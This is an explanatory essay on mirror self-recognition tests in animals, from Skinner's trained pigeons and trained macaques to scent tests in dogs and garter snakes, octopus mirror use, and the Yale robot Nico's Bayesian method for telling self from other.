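The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner thought science should explain behaviour by an animal's surroundings and past learning, without appealing to its mind. In 1981 he, Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza published a study of three pigeons. Pigeons do not normally peck at their own bodies or use mirrors, so the researchers taught each bird these two skills separately over ten days.

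To teach a bird to peck itself, the researchers stuck blue dots, one at a time, on parts of its body that it could see, with no mirror present, and gave it food for pecking them. The number of pecks needed to earn food varied. By the end, each bird would look over its body, find a dot and peck it.

To teach mirror use, they put a mirror in the chamber and rewarded pecks at blue dots on the walls and floor. They then flashed the dots briefly, so that the bird had to peck the place where a dot had been. Finally, they flashed a dot only when the bird was facing the mirror, and the bird earned food by turning round and pecking where the dot had appeared. Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, put each bird's total time with the mirror at under 15 hours. None of the birds had seen a dot on its own body in a mirror.

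For the test, the researchers stuck a dot on the bird's breast and put a white bib round its neck. When the bird stood upright, it could just see the dot in the mirror, but if it lowered its head, the bib covered the dot. No bird pecked at the dot during three minutes with the mirror covered, which suggests that they could neither see nor feel it. When the researchers uncovered the mirror, each bird walked up to it and within seconds began pecking at the part of the bib over the dot. Observers counted 29 of these pecks from the three birds in three minutes. One bird also wore the bib without a dot, and it did not peck there when the mirror was uncovered.

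Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, reports that the last bird kept pecking for more than six minutes, although the researchers gave no food during the test. Animals that have received food after an unpredictable number of responses usually continue long after the food stops, so this does not mean that the bird was curious about the dot. Epstein and Koerner also note that the pigeons responded at more than ten times the rate of Gallup's chimpanzees, but nobody had rewarded the chimpanzees for touching spots.

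Epstein and Koerner argue that chimpanzees and children pass because they have already learned the same two skills: touching spots on their bodies and using a mirror. They describe how a chimpanzee might learn to use a mirror without a teacher. While cleaning its teeth in front of one, it finds that it can get more food out by watching the image to adjust its hand, and the food rewards it for using the mirror. They think that explaining this behaviour by a self-concept is like explaining a liquid's slow flow by its viscosity, which only describes the flow.

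The comparison with viscosity weakens the self-concept explanation less than it seems to, because viscosity is a useful explanation once one can measure it in one situation and predict what happens in another. Gallup wanted the self-concept to work this way when he predicted that animals that pass the mirror test would also understand other minds. Whether pigeons can learn to peck a dot doesn't settle whether that prediction holds.

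Monkeys are a bigger problem for Epstein and Koerner. Macaques touch marks on their bellies, and Itakura's macaques learned to use mirrors. The macaque that Gallup kept with a mirror for five months had plenty of time to groom itself in front of it, but did not learn to use its reflection as the imagined chimpanzee does. Epstein and Koerner could reply that nobody had carefully taught one monkey both skills.

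### Repeating the pigeon study

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the result. In 1982 Gelhard, Wohlman and Thompson reported that they had failed to train two pigeons properly and had given up on one after nearly a year. Thompson and a colleague also reported failures in 1986 and 1994. Epstein and Koerner blamed the 1982 failure on poor training, and say Thompson told them he had "no doubt" the original birds had done what the researchers claimed. They also cite a 1984 study by Cheney in which all four pigeons passed.

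Uchino and Watanabe later trained two pigeons to pass the mirror test (*Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, 2014). They argue that an animal needs both self-directed behaviour and mirror use to pass, so testing one that lacks either may produce a false negative. This could explain the earlier failures, but it also makes it easy to blame any failure on the training. Researchers can avoid this by checking that a bird has both skills before the final test.

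It is hard to check whether an animal is using a mirror. In a study at Ruhr University Bochum, pigeons seemed to use a reflection to find hidden food, but when they could use only one eye, they went to the mirror and tried to walk through it. The researchers concluded that the birds had not been using the reflection to find the food. A pigeon can see almost all the way round its head, so Skinner's birds might also have glimpsed some of the flashed dots directly. This would not explain the final test, where they pecked at the hidden dot only when they had the mirror.

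By 2014 few people doubted that pigeons could learn to pass, but most denied that this was evidence of self-awareness. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) describes Gallup making his usual objection, that the birds had not explored their own bodies in the mirror before anyone marked them. De Waal said that it takes "enormous effort" to make pigeons do what apes and elephants do spontaneously the first time they are marked. That overstates the contrast, because Skinner's birds had less than 15 hours with a mirror, while Gallup's chimpanzees had about 80, and only one of the three elephants passed.

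Gallup's objection is stronger, but in making it he concedes a point to Skinner. If a pigeon can find the mark without recognising itself, the evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves must come largely from what they do without training, such as picking their teeth at a mirror. The mark test can only support that evidence.

Training also produced a partial pass in Mopie, a male gorilla who had failed the mark test in Shillito's study. Anderson and Gallup describe how researchers later taught him to peel stickers off the walls and his own body and exchange them for food. After looking in a mirror, he found a sticker on his head and traded it in. He might have felt the sticker, but not the laser dots that the researchers used next. He touched a dot below his chin that he could see only in the mirror, and ignored one on his head.

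### Rhesus monkeys and the laser

In 2015 Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues in Shanghai reported that they had trained rhesus monkeys to pass the mirror test. They sat each monkey in a chair facing a mirror and used a laser to irritate a spot on its face. The monkey earned food by touching the spot. After two to five weeks of training, the monkeys also touched their faces when the light was too weak to feel, or when the mark was an odourless dye.

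Asian Scientist's *Monkeys Taught To Recognize Themselves In The Mirror* (2015) reports that the trained monkeys also used mirrors, without prompting, to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see. The researchers concluded that monkeys have the "hardware" for self-recognition and need training to acquire the "software".

One explanation is that the monkeys had learned to touch their own faces whenever they saw a monkey with a spot. To test this, the team put trained monkeys with a marked monkey that had not been trained. According to Discover's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror*, the trained monkeys rubbed and licked the other monkey's mark and left their own faces alone. This rules out that explanation, but they might still have learned to touch their faces only when they saw a spotted monkey in a mirror, which was how they had earned their food.

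Anderson and Gallup call the result a "trained simulation" of self-recognition. They point out that training took up to 38 days and thousands of trials, and that the monkeys had extensive experience with the marks before the test. Gallup's chimpanzees had never seen a mark or had any reason to expect one. The dye in the Shanghai videos also looked fresh, so the monkeys might have seen or felt it without a mirror.

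They also object that the trained monkeys touched laser spots on the cage wall just as they touched spots on visible parts of their bodies, and conclude that the monkeys were treating their bodies as part of their surroundings. This does not follow, because a person paid to touch spots would touch them on a wall and on an arm and still know which was which. The behaviour does suggest that the monkeys touched spots for the reward, so a touch is weak evidence that a monkey was interested in its own appearance.

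Anderson and Gallup also object that the monkeys inspected themselves in simpler and more stereotyped ways than chimpanzees do. In the videos, the monkeys mostly checked their bodies or pulled at the hair on their faces and heads.

### Training without marks on the face

The Shanghai team then changed the training to answer the criticism that they had taught the monkeys a conditioned response. In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association* (2017), Chang, Zhang and colleagues trained three new monkeys to touch light spots on a board beside them. The monkeys could see the spots only in the mirror. The task linked vision to proprioception, which is much the same as kinaesthesia, because a monkey had to learn how far and in which direction to move its arm to reach a spot it saw in the mirror.

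After several weeks, the researchers shone the light on the monkeys' faces for the first time, and all three touched the lit spot. They also passed a mark test with dye, both in the chair and in their home cages. In the home cages they used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see, which untrained monkeys did not do.

The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017) proposes that monkeys already have a sense of their own bodies but fail the mark test because they cannot connect what they see in a mirror with what they feel. On this interpretation, training supplies that connection, and the monkeys then really do recognise themselves. This is close to Mitchell's theory, which also treats a pass taught in this way as real.

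The transfer from the board to the face is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it seems, because a monkey that has learned to reach for the real position of any spot it sees in a mirror can find one on its face without knowing that the face is its own. Skinner's pigeons made a similar transfer, from dots on the walls to a dot on the breast. The dye test has the same weakness, because the dye is also a coloured spot.

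### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

The self-inspection is better evidence for the team's interpretation, because nobody had rewarded the monkeys for using a mirror to look at their genitals, and there was no spot to reach for. Gallup accepts this behaviour as evidence in chimpanzees, so he needs a reason to discount it in trained monkeys.

He could argue that the behaviour might not be the same, as he and Anderson did about the 2015 videos, although they wrote their critique before the 2017 study, so it doesn't cover the later monkeys. He could also argue that the behaviour was not spontaneous, since Ahmad and colleagues give spontaneity as part of the usual criterion. Inspection that appears only after weeks of training is spontaneous in the sense that nobody taught it, but not in the sense that it would have happened without the training.

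Learning alone should not disqualify a pass, because chimpanzees also need experience with a mirror, as do adults who gain sight late in life. A pass should not count if the evidence shows that the animal learned only to produce the behaviour the test scores.

In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, Rajala and colleagues (2010) described macaques that failed the mark test but used mirrors to groom around their head implants and look at their genitals. The researchers think the monkeys learned this by noticing that the reflection moved as they did. Skinner's pigeons, by contrast, found the mark, although pigeons do not naturally inspect themselves. Self-inspection and mark-touching can therefore occur separately, and training an animal to touch marks does not necessarily teach it to inspect itself.

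The other study, *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (Bretas and colleagues, 2021), did not reward self-directed behaviour. Over two weeks, one female Japanese macaque sat in front of a full-body mirror while an experimenter gently touched her and moved her limbs. She was given a little food, but only to keep her calm. She then repeatedly touched laser spots that she could see on her body only in the mirror, and groomed areas she could not see directly.

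The study involved a single animal, and some of the food may by chance have followed a touch. But it makes it harder to argue that monkeys pass only because they have been rewarded for touching spots. It also fits the Shanghai team's idea, since the touching and moving would have helped her connect the body she saw with the one she felt. In other experiments, after long training with tools and video, some brain cells in macaques responded when an object approached the monkey's hand on a screen, as they did when it approached the real hand. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (2011), an earlier article by Anderson and Gallup, calls the relationship between this training and natural self-recognition unclear.

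Even if the trainers are right, the monkeys have a sense of their own bodies, which doesn't support Gallup's larger claim about other minds. Gallup and Anderson propose checking whether trained monkeys also show consolation, empathy and perspective-taking. A negative result would fit their view, but also the Shanghai team's, which doesn't predict any of these.

Anderson and Gallup also suggest a task that Emil Menzel and colleagues gave chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys in 1985. The animal had to reach round a barrier for hidden food while watching its own hand in a mirror. Chimpanzees did this easily, but the monkeys threatened the reflected hand as if it belonged to another monkey. The task would have been a good test of the 2015 monkeys but a much weaker test of the 2017 monkeys, because reaching for targets seen only in a mirror is almost exactly what they had learned to do.

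Their most useful proposal is to take the mirror away for a while and then return it. Macaques used to a mirror often start treating the reflection as another animal again after only a few days without one, even if they have lived with mirrors all their lives. Two young chimpanzees still recognised themselves after a year without a mirror. A trained monkey might remember for months how to touch a spot, so the researchers should leave the monkey unmarked and watch what it does when it first sees its reflection again. If it threatened the reflection, that would be strong evidence that it had never recognised itself in the mirror.

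## Tests that use smell, the body or a different response

The mark test, with or without training, suits only animals that see well, care about marks and can reach them. Researchers have adapted it for other animals. Some use a smell instead of an image, some drop the image and test what the animal knows about its own body, and some keep the mirror but look for a different response.

### Smell instead of sight

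Dogs show little interest in their reflections but a lot in urine, so the biologist Marc Bekoff used urine to test his own dog, Jethro. Over five winters he moved patches of urine-soaked snow so that Jethro came across his own and other dogs' urine in unexpected places. Jethro spent less time sniffing his own, so he could evidently tell it from the rest. But he could have done this by sorting smells into familiar and unfamiliar, without connecting any of them with himself.

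In *Smelling themselves*, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz (2017) describes a test that added a mark to dogs' own urine. Thirty-six dogs that had taken classes in scent work had 30 seconds at a time to sniff two small tins with holes in their lids. In one comparison, both tins held the dog's own urine, but one also held the mark, a sliver of spleen from a dog with cancer, used because dogs readily notice the smell of diseased tissue. In another comparison, the second tin held the urine of an unknown dog.

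The dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when it carried the mark, and sniffed the unknown dog's urine for longer than their own. Thirteen dogs also sniffed their own urine and that of a dog they lived with, and showed no preference.

Gallup and Anderson objected in 2018 that an animal can take an interest in an altered smell without recognising itself. Someone who opens a carton of milk that smells of onions will sniff it again without thinking the milk is part of them. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight* reports that Gallup did not think the evidence supported Horowitz's conclusion. In Villaggio Globale's *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*, Roberto Cazzolla Gatti, who had run a smell test on dogs before Horowitz, generally agrees with Gallup and Anderson and complains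 that Horowitz overlooked earlier work.

A still simpler explanation is that the dogs liked the smell of the spleen. Horowitz controlled for this with a tin containing only the spleen, but the dogs did not sniff the marked urine for significantly longer than the spleen alone. She therefore ran a second experiment with 12 new dogs and a milder mark, cotton scented with aniseed oil. These dogs sniffed the marked urine for longer than either their plain urine or the aniseed alone. They showed no preference between plain urine and aniseed, although only eight dogs provided data for that comparison.

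The second experiment rules out part of the objection, because the mark was not attractive by itself. The dogs might still find any mixture of urine and aniseed more interesting than either smell alone. Horowitz says this could be tested by comparing a dog's response to its own marked urine with its response to the marked urine of a dog it lives with.

Horowitz's other evidence is weaker. In the first experiment, the dogs went back to the tins more often when choosing between their plain and marked urine than when choosing between marked urine and the mark alone. She reports a p-value of 0.042, which matches a one-sided test. The two-sided test she used for sniffing time would give about 0.08.

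Sniffing a tin also differs from touching a mark, because a chimpanzee that passes the mark test explores its own body, whereas the dogs explored the tin. Horowitz argues that the two are equivalent because no mark test requires the animal to remove the mark, only to explore it. But sniffing the tin for longer is more like looking into the mirror for longer, which Gallup had already refused to accept as recognition in Hauser's tamarins. A closer counterpart would be a dog that smelled the altered urine and then sniffed itself.

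### The garter snakes

Snakes learn about one another from chemicals in the skin, which they pick up by flicking their tongues. *Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake* (Freiburger, Miller and Skinner, 2024) included the control that the dog study lacked. The researchers wiped cotton pads along the bellies of 36 Eastern garter snakes and 18 ball pythons, and used a few drops of olive oil as the mark. Each snake then spent 20 minutes in a long box with a different pad at each end. In some trials, one pad carried the snake's own marked scent and the other carried the marked scent of a familiar snake of the same sex.

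The garter snakes directed more long tongue-flicks, in which the tongue waves four or more times before going back in, at their own marked scent than at their plain scent, the oil alone or the other snake's marked scent. The Bayes factor for the comparison with the other snake's marked scent was 156, meaning the data were 156 times more probable if the snakes had a preference than if they had none. Adding oil to the other snake's scent made no detectable difference to how much attention the snakes gave it.

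So garter snakes are not simply interested in any mixture of olive oil and snake scent. The result also weakens the objection about altered smells, because altering another snake's smell had no such effect. But the snakes probably knew their own scent better. The other snake lived in the same room and the subject had met it in earlier experiments on social behaviour, whereas a snake's own scent is around it all day. A memory of one very familiar scent and an interest in changes to it would be enough to explain the result. A better comparison would use the scent of a snake that had shared the subject's cage for months.

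The effect also appeared in only one of three measures, long tongue-flicks. The garter snakes did not differ in short tongue-flicks or in the time they spent near each pad. Noam Miller, one of the researchers, told Tomorrow's World Today that snakes make long flicks only when they are investigating something. That is a reasonable argument for relying on long flicks, and the preference was too strong to dismiss as a chance result from testing three measures.

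Ball pythons showed no preference on any measure. Miller suggests garter snakes do better because they are more social, but the philosopher Johannes Brandl replies in the same article that some species may just be more inclined to interact with the experiment. Comparing these two species cannot settle the question, because they also differ in how they hunt and where they live.

Simpler studies test only whether a reptile can tell its own chemicals from another animal's. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, a 2023 review, describes one in which male garter snakes flicked their tongues more at their own bedding than at a littermate's, while females made no distinction. Szabo and Ringler (2023), in *Geckos differentiate self from other using both skin and faecal chemicals*, found that geckos can also tell the difference. These results are hard to interpret because researchers count a preference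 in either direction as a success. Dogs sniff other dogs' urine for longer than their own, whereas male garter snakes respond more to their own scent.

Smell tests measure whether an animal keeps a record of how it normally smells, which the mark test cannot. Such a record could help a wild animal tell that it has already passed a place or, if its scent has changed, that it is ill. The animal could use this record without knowing that the scent is its own. A snake following its scent home, for example, would only need to know that this smell leads there.

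### The animal's own body

In another group of tests, the animal has to deal with its body as an object that has weight and can get in the way. These tests use no image.

Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik (2017) adapted a toddler task for Asian elephants. The elephant had to stand on a mat, pick up a stick and pass it to an experimenter. In the test trials a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant could not pass it while its own weight held the mat down. The elephants stepped off significantly more often in these trials than in control trials, where they could pass the stick without moving. Lenkei and colleagues (2021) gave dogs a similar task with a toy. The dogs left the mat sooner and more often when the toy was tied to it than when the toy was fixed to the ground, where getting off would not help.

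The control with the fixed toy excludes a simple habit of walking off whenever something will not move. The remaining explanation is that the animal connects a failed pull with where it is standing. It could learn this from the feel of the mat tugging at its feet, or by trying things until one worked, so its first few trials are more informative than its average. However, the dogs had presumably stood on blankets and pulled at them before the test.

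These tasks require more than the ecological self. The elephant has to treat its own weight as the obstacle and move it to reach a goal. Mirror tests do not measure this kind of knowledge about the body. It does not depend on sight or on an interest in one's appearance, so dogs can succeed even though they show no sign of recognising themselves in mirrors. Neither experiment shows whether the animal knows what it looks like.

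### Which cursor is mine?

Experiments with computer cursors test whether an animal can tell which events it is causing. Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga (2011) trained chimpanzees to move a cursor on a screen by hand. A second, identical-looking cursor moved at the same time but replayed earlier movements. The chimpanzees learned to identify the cursor they were controlling, which they could do only by noticing which one moved as their hand did.

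The chimpanzees had to detect that a movement they saw matched one they felt, which five-month-old babies can also do. Because experimenters reward the right choice, an animal could learn to pick the cursor that moves with its hand, as it might learn to pick a red square over a blue one, without thinking about who is moving the cursor.

The same task is more useful when monkeys do it. In 2012 Justin Couchman trained rhesus monkeys and people to move an icon with a joystick while a second icon partly copied their movements. The monkeys could pick out the icon they controlled, although untrained rhesus monkeys fail the mark test. Mitchell, with his matching theory, has to explain why monkeys can do this with an icon but not with a mirror. He could fairly reply that following one moving icon is much easier than forming an image of one's whole body from the feel of its movements, but then monkeys'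 failure with mirrors can't be due only to an inability to detect a match.

### False limbs

In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's hand, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both at the same time. Many people soon feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Makoto Wada and colleagues (2016) tried this on mice with a rubber tail. After they had stroked the real and rubber tails in sync, the mice reacted as if the rubber tail were their own when someone grasped it. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* reports a similar effect with an imitation forelimb.

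Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda (2025) found the rubber hand illusion in octopuses. They hid one of an octopus's arms behind a partition, placed a soft false arm in its view, stroked both arms in time with each other, and then pinched the false arm with tweezers. The octopuses reacted defensively, but not when the strokes were out of time, so the sight of the tweezers alone does not explain the reaction.

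An animal can be fooled in this way without thinking about its body, as long as its nervous system combines touches and sights that occur together to work out where the body is. An advantage over the mark test is that training is an unlikely explanation, because nobody rewards an animal for flinching when a false limb is pinched. The illusion also shows that an animal's sense of which parts belong to it can change within minutes, which fits the Shanghai team's proposal that its monkeys' difficulty with mirrors lay in connecting the seen body with the felt one.

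### The rooster and the hawk

Roosters that see a hawk overhead usually give an alarm call if they have company and stay silent if they are alone. Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, used this habit to test whether a rooster treats its reflection as company. They put each bird in one half of a small arena. The other half was empty, hidden by a mirror, or occupied by a second rooster behind a transparent partition. In each condition, they projected the silhouette of a hawk onto the ceiling three times, for 15 seconds each time.

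Of 68 roosters, 58 completed all three conditions. Out of a possible three calls, they averaged 1.33 when they could see the other rooster, 0.43 in front of the mirror and 0.29 when alone. The difference between the mirror and alone conditions was not significant. In a further control with 28 birds, the team hid a second rooster behind the mirror, where the subject could have smelled or heard it. These birds averaged 0.39 calls, against 1.07 when they could see the other bird, so the calls depended on seeing it.

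Eighteen of the roosters also took a standard mark test, with pink powder below the beak, and none passed. With a mirror and a visible mark, the birds aimed 21 per cent of their self-directed behaviour at the marked area, compared with 16 to 17 per cent in the three control conditions, which was not a significant difference. The birds did not go through the stages that usually come before a pass. Hillemacher and colleagues argue that the mark test missed an ability that the alarm calls revealed.

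But a rooster can decline to warn its reflection without recognising itself, just as a person would not warn a shop-window dummy. Smithsonian magazine's *Roosters May Recognize Their Reflections in Mirrors, Study Suggests* reports that Hillemacher told the Guardian the birds might equally have seen an odd rooster that mimicked their every move. Hillemacher's paper adds that a bird that has just seen a hawk may have no time to work out what is in the mirror.

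The team's account of alarm calls suggests another explanation. Roosters call most readily for hens and related males, and keep quiet in front of an unrelated rival. The subjects lived in all-male groups and the companion was always of the same breed, so they probably knew the companion. The bird in the mirror was a male they had never met. If they took it for a rival, that would explain their silence. They did not fight the mirror more than the bare wire partition, which is some evidence against this, but the experiment needed a condition with an unfamiliar rooster behind the glass.

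Other birds also treat reflections differently from live birds. Pigeons competing for food were more active and showed more signs of stress when facing a rival behind a transparent panel than when facing a mirror, according to *Conscious birds*. Scrub jays move hidden food to a new place if another bird has watched them hide it, but in front of a mirror they behaved much as they did alone. Unlike the mark test, these tests measure whether an animal takes its reflection for an ordinary member of its species. An animal that doesn't may take the reflection for itself, find it peculiar or ignore it.

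### Using a mirror as a tool

Many animals that fail the mark test can find hidden food with a mirror, including gibbons, pigs, sea lions, grey parrots and New Caledonian crows. Povinelli reported in 1989 that the two Asian elephants that failed the earlier mark test could do it too. An animal might search for food just because a mirror has excited it, so *Domestic chickens solving mirror-mediated spatial location tasks uncovering their cognitive abilities*, a study of hens, included trials with a non-reflective surface. Nine of the hens had at first threatened or attacked their reflections, and five had pecked at the reflected food.

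Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026) provided the first evidence of mirror use in an invertebrate in *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*. They began by hiding a live crab in a jar so that each of three octopuses could see it only in a mirror. On the first trial, all three went for the reflection and ignored the real crab when it came into view. Each needed 10 to 12 trials to learn to go straight to the jar.

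For the test, the experimenters placed each octopus in a chamber against the back wall of the tank, open at the top and front and facing a mirror. They projected a moving image of a crab on to the back wall, to the left or right of the chamber, so that the octopus could see it only in the mirror. The octopus earned a live crab by going to the side of the back wall where the image was, rather than towards the reflection. Excluding trials in which an octopus touched the mirror, the three octopuses chose correctly in 22 of 30 trials.

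In 59 per cent of the correct trials, they climbed over the chamber's side wall towards a place they could not yet see, rather than leaving by the front, where they could have seen the projected crab and turned towards it. This is good evidence that they used the reflection to choose which way to go.

The sample was only three octopuses, though, and only one of them individually did better than chance on a one-sided test. Another went to the right in seven of its eight choices. Simulations that allowed for such side preferences still favoured real mirror use by the group.

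A mirror facing an animal does not swap left and right, so an octopus could succeed with the rule "go back on the side where the crab appears". Kieseler and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish this learned association from an understanding of the tank's layout. They favour the second explanation, partly because all three octopuses chose correctly on their first test trial, although the chance of this happening by guessing is one in eight.

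Kohda and colleagues think mirror use shows self-recognition because animals that use mirrors have stopped attacking their reflections, or at least are no longer distracted by them, and many perform contingency testing. In their view, the animals worked out that the image was themselves before they began using the mirror to find food.

The first part of the argument has a gap, because an animal may stop reacting to its reflection out of boredom. The second is better evidence, but an animal can learn that an image copies its movements without concluding that the image is itself. Most importantly, using a mirror to find something does not require seeing oneself in it. A driver can see in the rear-view mirror that a lorry is close behind without looking at her own face. She has to know where she is in relation to the mirror and the lorry. This knowledge belongs to the ecological self, and an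 octopus needs the same kind of knowledge to get round its tank.

Octopuses are a difficult case for Kohda's hypothesis. Cephalopods, including octopuses, react to their mirror images as though they were other members of their species, but three octopuses learned to find crabs with a mirror once they were used to it. Kieseler and colleagues consider self-recognition in octopuses an open question and mention that other researchers have begun to adapt the mark test for them. Kohda's hypothesis predicts that octopuses skilled with mirrors would respond to a mark they cared about. That prediction did not hold for the marmosets marked with chocolate cream, which were also skilled with mirrors.

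## Robots programmed to recognise themselves in a mirror

Researchers can only infer how an octopus uses a mirror to find a crab, but they know much more about a robot because engineers wrote its program and chose what it would learn. When a robot succeeds in front of a mirror, researchers can therefore ask how much of that ability the designers supplied and how much the robot learned using its own cameras and motors.

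### Matching movements to motors

Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University, has a head and an arm that move like those of a one-year-old child. In 2004 Philipp Michel, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati programmed it to pick out its own reflection by a simple form of kinaesthetic-visual matching. Nico moved its arm repeatedly to learn the usual range of delays between a motor command and the first movement in its camera image. It then labelled as itself anything that began to move within that range. If the delay were usually between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, Nico would label as itself an arm in the mirror that started moving 0.3 seconds after a command, but not a person who started moving a second after it.

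A person who happens to move at the right moment can fool this kind of method. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, describe a replacement that makes far fewer such errors. The program follows each moving patch in the camera image. About nine times a second it records whether the robot's motors are running and whether the patch is moving, and it compares three explanations of the patch:

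- **Inanimate:** the patch moves only at random, with a small probability r at each step.
- **Self:** the probability that the patch moves depends on whether the robot's own motors are running.
- **Other agent:** the patch behaves as it would under "self", but the motors belong to someone else, so the robot has to guess when they are running.

For each explanation the program keeps a likelihood, L, which is the probability of everything the patch has done so far if that explanation is true. Each L starts at 1. For "inanimate", the program multiplies L by r whenever the patch moves and by 1 − r whenever it stays still. For "self", the rule is:

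new L(self) = old L(self) × P(what the patch did | what the robot's motors did)

For "other agent", the program keeps two running totals, A(on) and A(off), one for each state of the other agent's motors. Both start at 0.5.

new A(on) = P(what the patch did | on) × [old A(on) × P(stay on) + old A(off) × P(start)]

new A(off) = P(what the patch did | off) × [old A(off) × P(stay off) + old A(on) × P(stop)]

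L(other) = A(on) + A(off)

The program turns the likelihoods into probabilities. It multiplies each L by a prior, which is its starting estimate of how common that kind of object is, and divides each product by the sum of all three. Gold and Scassellati set the priors at 0.8 for inanimate objects and 0.1 each for self and other agents.

As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose a patch moves with probability 0.7 when its motors are on and 0.1 when they are off, r is 0.02, and another agent's motors switch on or off with probability 0.1 at each step. Nico runs its motors, stops them and runs them again, and the patch in the mirror moves, stops and moves again.

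| Step | Nico's motors | Patch | L(self) | L(other) | L(inanimate) | Probability of self | Probability of other | Probability of inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | On | Moves | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 56% | 32% | 13% |
| 2 | Off | Still | 0.63 | 0.168 | 0.0196 | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | On | Moves | 0.441 | 0.073 | 0.0004 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

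After the first step, the weighted likelihoods are 0.07 for self, 0.04 for another agent and 0.016 for an inanimate object, so the probability of self is 0.07 divided by 0.126, or 56 per cent. The second step counts against another agent because someone who has just been moving will probably still be moving. If the patch had done the same while Nico's motors were off, on and off, the probability after three steps would be 92 per cent for another agent and only 4 per cent for self.

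### What Nico learned

Nico had to learn the probabilities for itself. Gold and Scassellati started all three at 0.5, far from their true values, and let the robot watch its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. During that time, students passed in the hall and the vision software sometimes lost track of the arm. By the end, the probability of seeing motion was about 0.73 when the motors were on and 0.11 when they were off, and r had fallen to 0.02.

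They then put Nico in front of a mirror. After a single arm movement, the program classified the reflection as self. It also classified Gold as another agent after observing him for two minutes while he checked his watch, drank from a bottle and juggled. The team repeated the whole procedure 20 times, including the learning, and the classifications were correct every time.

The designers supplied the three explanations, the priors and the software that cuts the image into moving patches. They also programmed in the assumption that other agents start and stop about as often as Nico does. Nico calculated the probabilities and applied them to a mirror it had never seen. The program records only whether something is moving, so it would also classify a person as self if they moved whenever Nico did. The vision software ignored anything that had not moved since the start of the experiment, so the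 program could classify Nico's arm but not its body.

Gold and Scassellati conclude that a subject can recognise itself in a mirror without the social understanding that Gallup's theory requires. They suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an organism adapts to new kinds of visual feedback. Their program does something like what Gallup expects of an animal with a self-concept, since Nico's model of another agent is a copy of its model of itself. But the copy represents only whether the other agent's motors are on, which is too little to count as theory of mind.

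In *I, robot*, Scassellati told Yale Alumni Magazine that Nico uses "this dumb simple algorithm" and that perhaps people should stop thinking of self-recognition as a high-level ability. He does not think Nico is self-aware, because it cannot reflect on itself. He also warns that children may not use the same method that works on a robot. He compares himself to an ornithologist who builds an aeroplane to learn about the forces acting on birds.

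His view fits what Nico did better than it fits the mark test. Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that Nico had no mark to find and did not have to connect a place in the mirror with a place on its own body. It also had no record of its normal appearance. They think these steps would be fairly easy, partly because pigeons can learn to find dots with a mirror. But rhesus monkeys fail the mark test without training, even though some could pick out their own icon on a screen, so matching is probably not the hard part.

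Gold and Scassellati suggest a possible reason why Nico needed four minutes, while children need nearly two years and chimpanzees need a few days with a mirror. They suggest that animals use richer models, which include where a moving limb should be. A reflected arm moves at the right time but appears in the wrong place, so a richer model might not classify it as the animal's own. This would explain why an animal that knows its body better could do worse than Nico at first, although nobody has tested the idea on a robot with such a model.

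### Finding an arm in space, and the headlines

Justin Hart, a doctoral student of Scassellati's, worked on how a robot can locate objects it sees in a mirror. In Hart and Scassellati (2012), *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, Nico uses a mirror as if it were a second camera. A mirror shows the view that a camera behind the glass would have, so a robot that has located this imaginary camera can calculate the real position of a reflected object.

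To find the camera's position, Nico held its hand in several poses in front of the mirror. It had already learned a model of its arm, so it could calculate where its hand was in each pose. The program looked for a single camera position that matched where the hand appeared in the mirror in every pose. The hand positions Nico then calculated from the reflection differed from those in its arm model by an average of 31.55 millimetres, compared with 5.12 millimetres when its cameras saw the hand directly.

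The designers supplied the geometry and a marker that made the hand easy to find. Nico then calculated how the mirror was placed relative to its body, which the 2007 program did not do. But the later work was further from the question of self-recognition, because the method assumed that the marker in the mirror was on the robot's own hand.

The press reported the work as a step towards self-awareness or as self-awareness itself. Despite its headline, BBC News's *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* opens by saying that Nico "could soon pass" the test. Physics Today's *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012) summarised the BBC's article under a stronger headline. VICE's *Everybody Run, We've Created a Self-Aware Robot* reported that, according to the robot's makers, "Nico knows who he is." Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* reported that Nico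 had passed, then quoted Hart explaining that his test differed from Gallup's and was about using a mirror for spatial reasoning.

Hart planned a mark test for Nico. According to the Yale Daily News, the robot would first learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring, then Hart would change something about its appearance and have it find the difference in a mirror. Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at Honda's research institute, told the student newspaper that the planned test involved "purely an image-processing program". *Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors*, a 2012 press report, says the team expected Nico to pass within a couple of months. A survey of robot mirror studies eight years later mentions Hart's thesis for its computer vision and geometry but does not mention a mark test.

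Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot* objects that Nico took nothing like a real mirror test and located its arm poorly, to within two centimetres, though the average error in the paper was over three. The article also argues that self-awareness needs counterparts of brain areas such as the thalamus, but it doesn't explain what a counterpart would have to do, so the argument is of little use for judging a machine.

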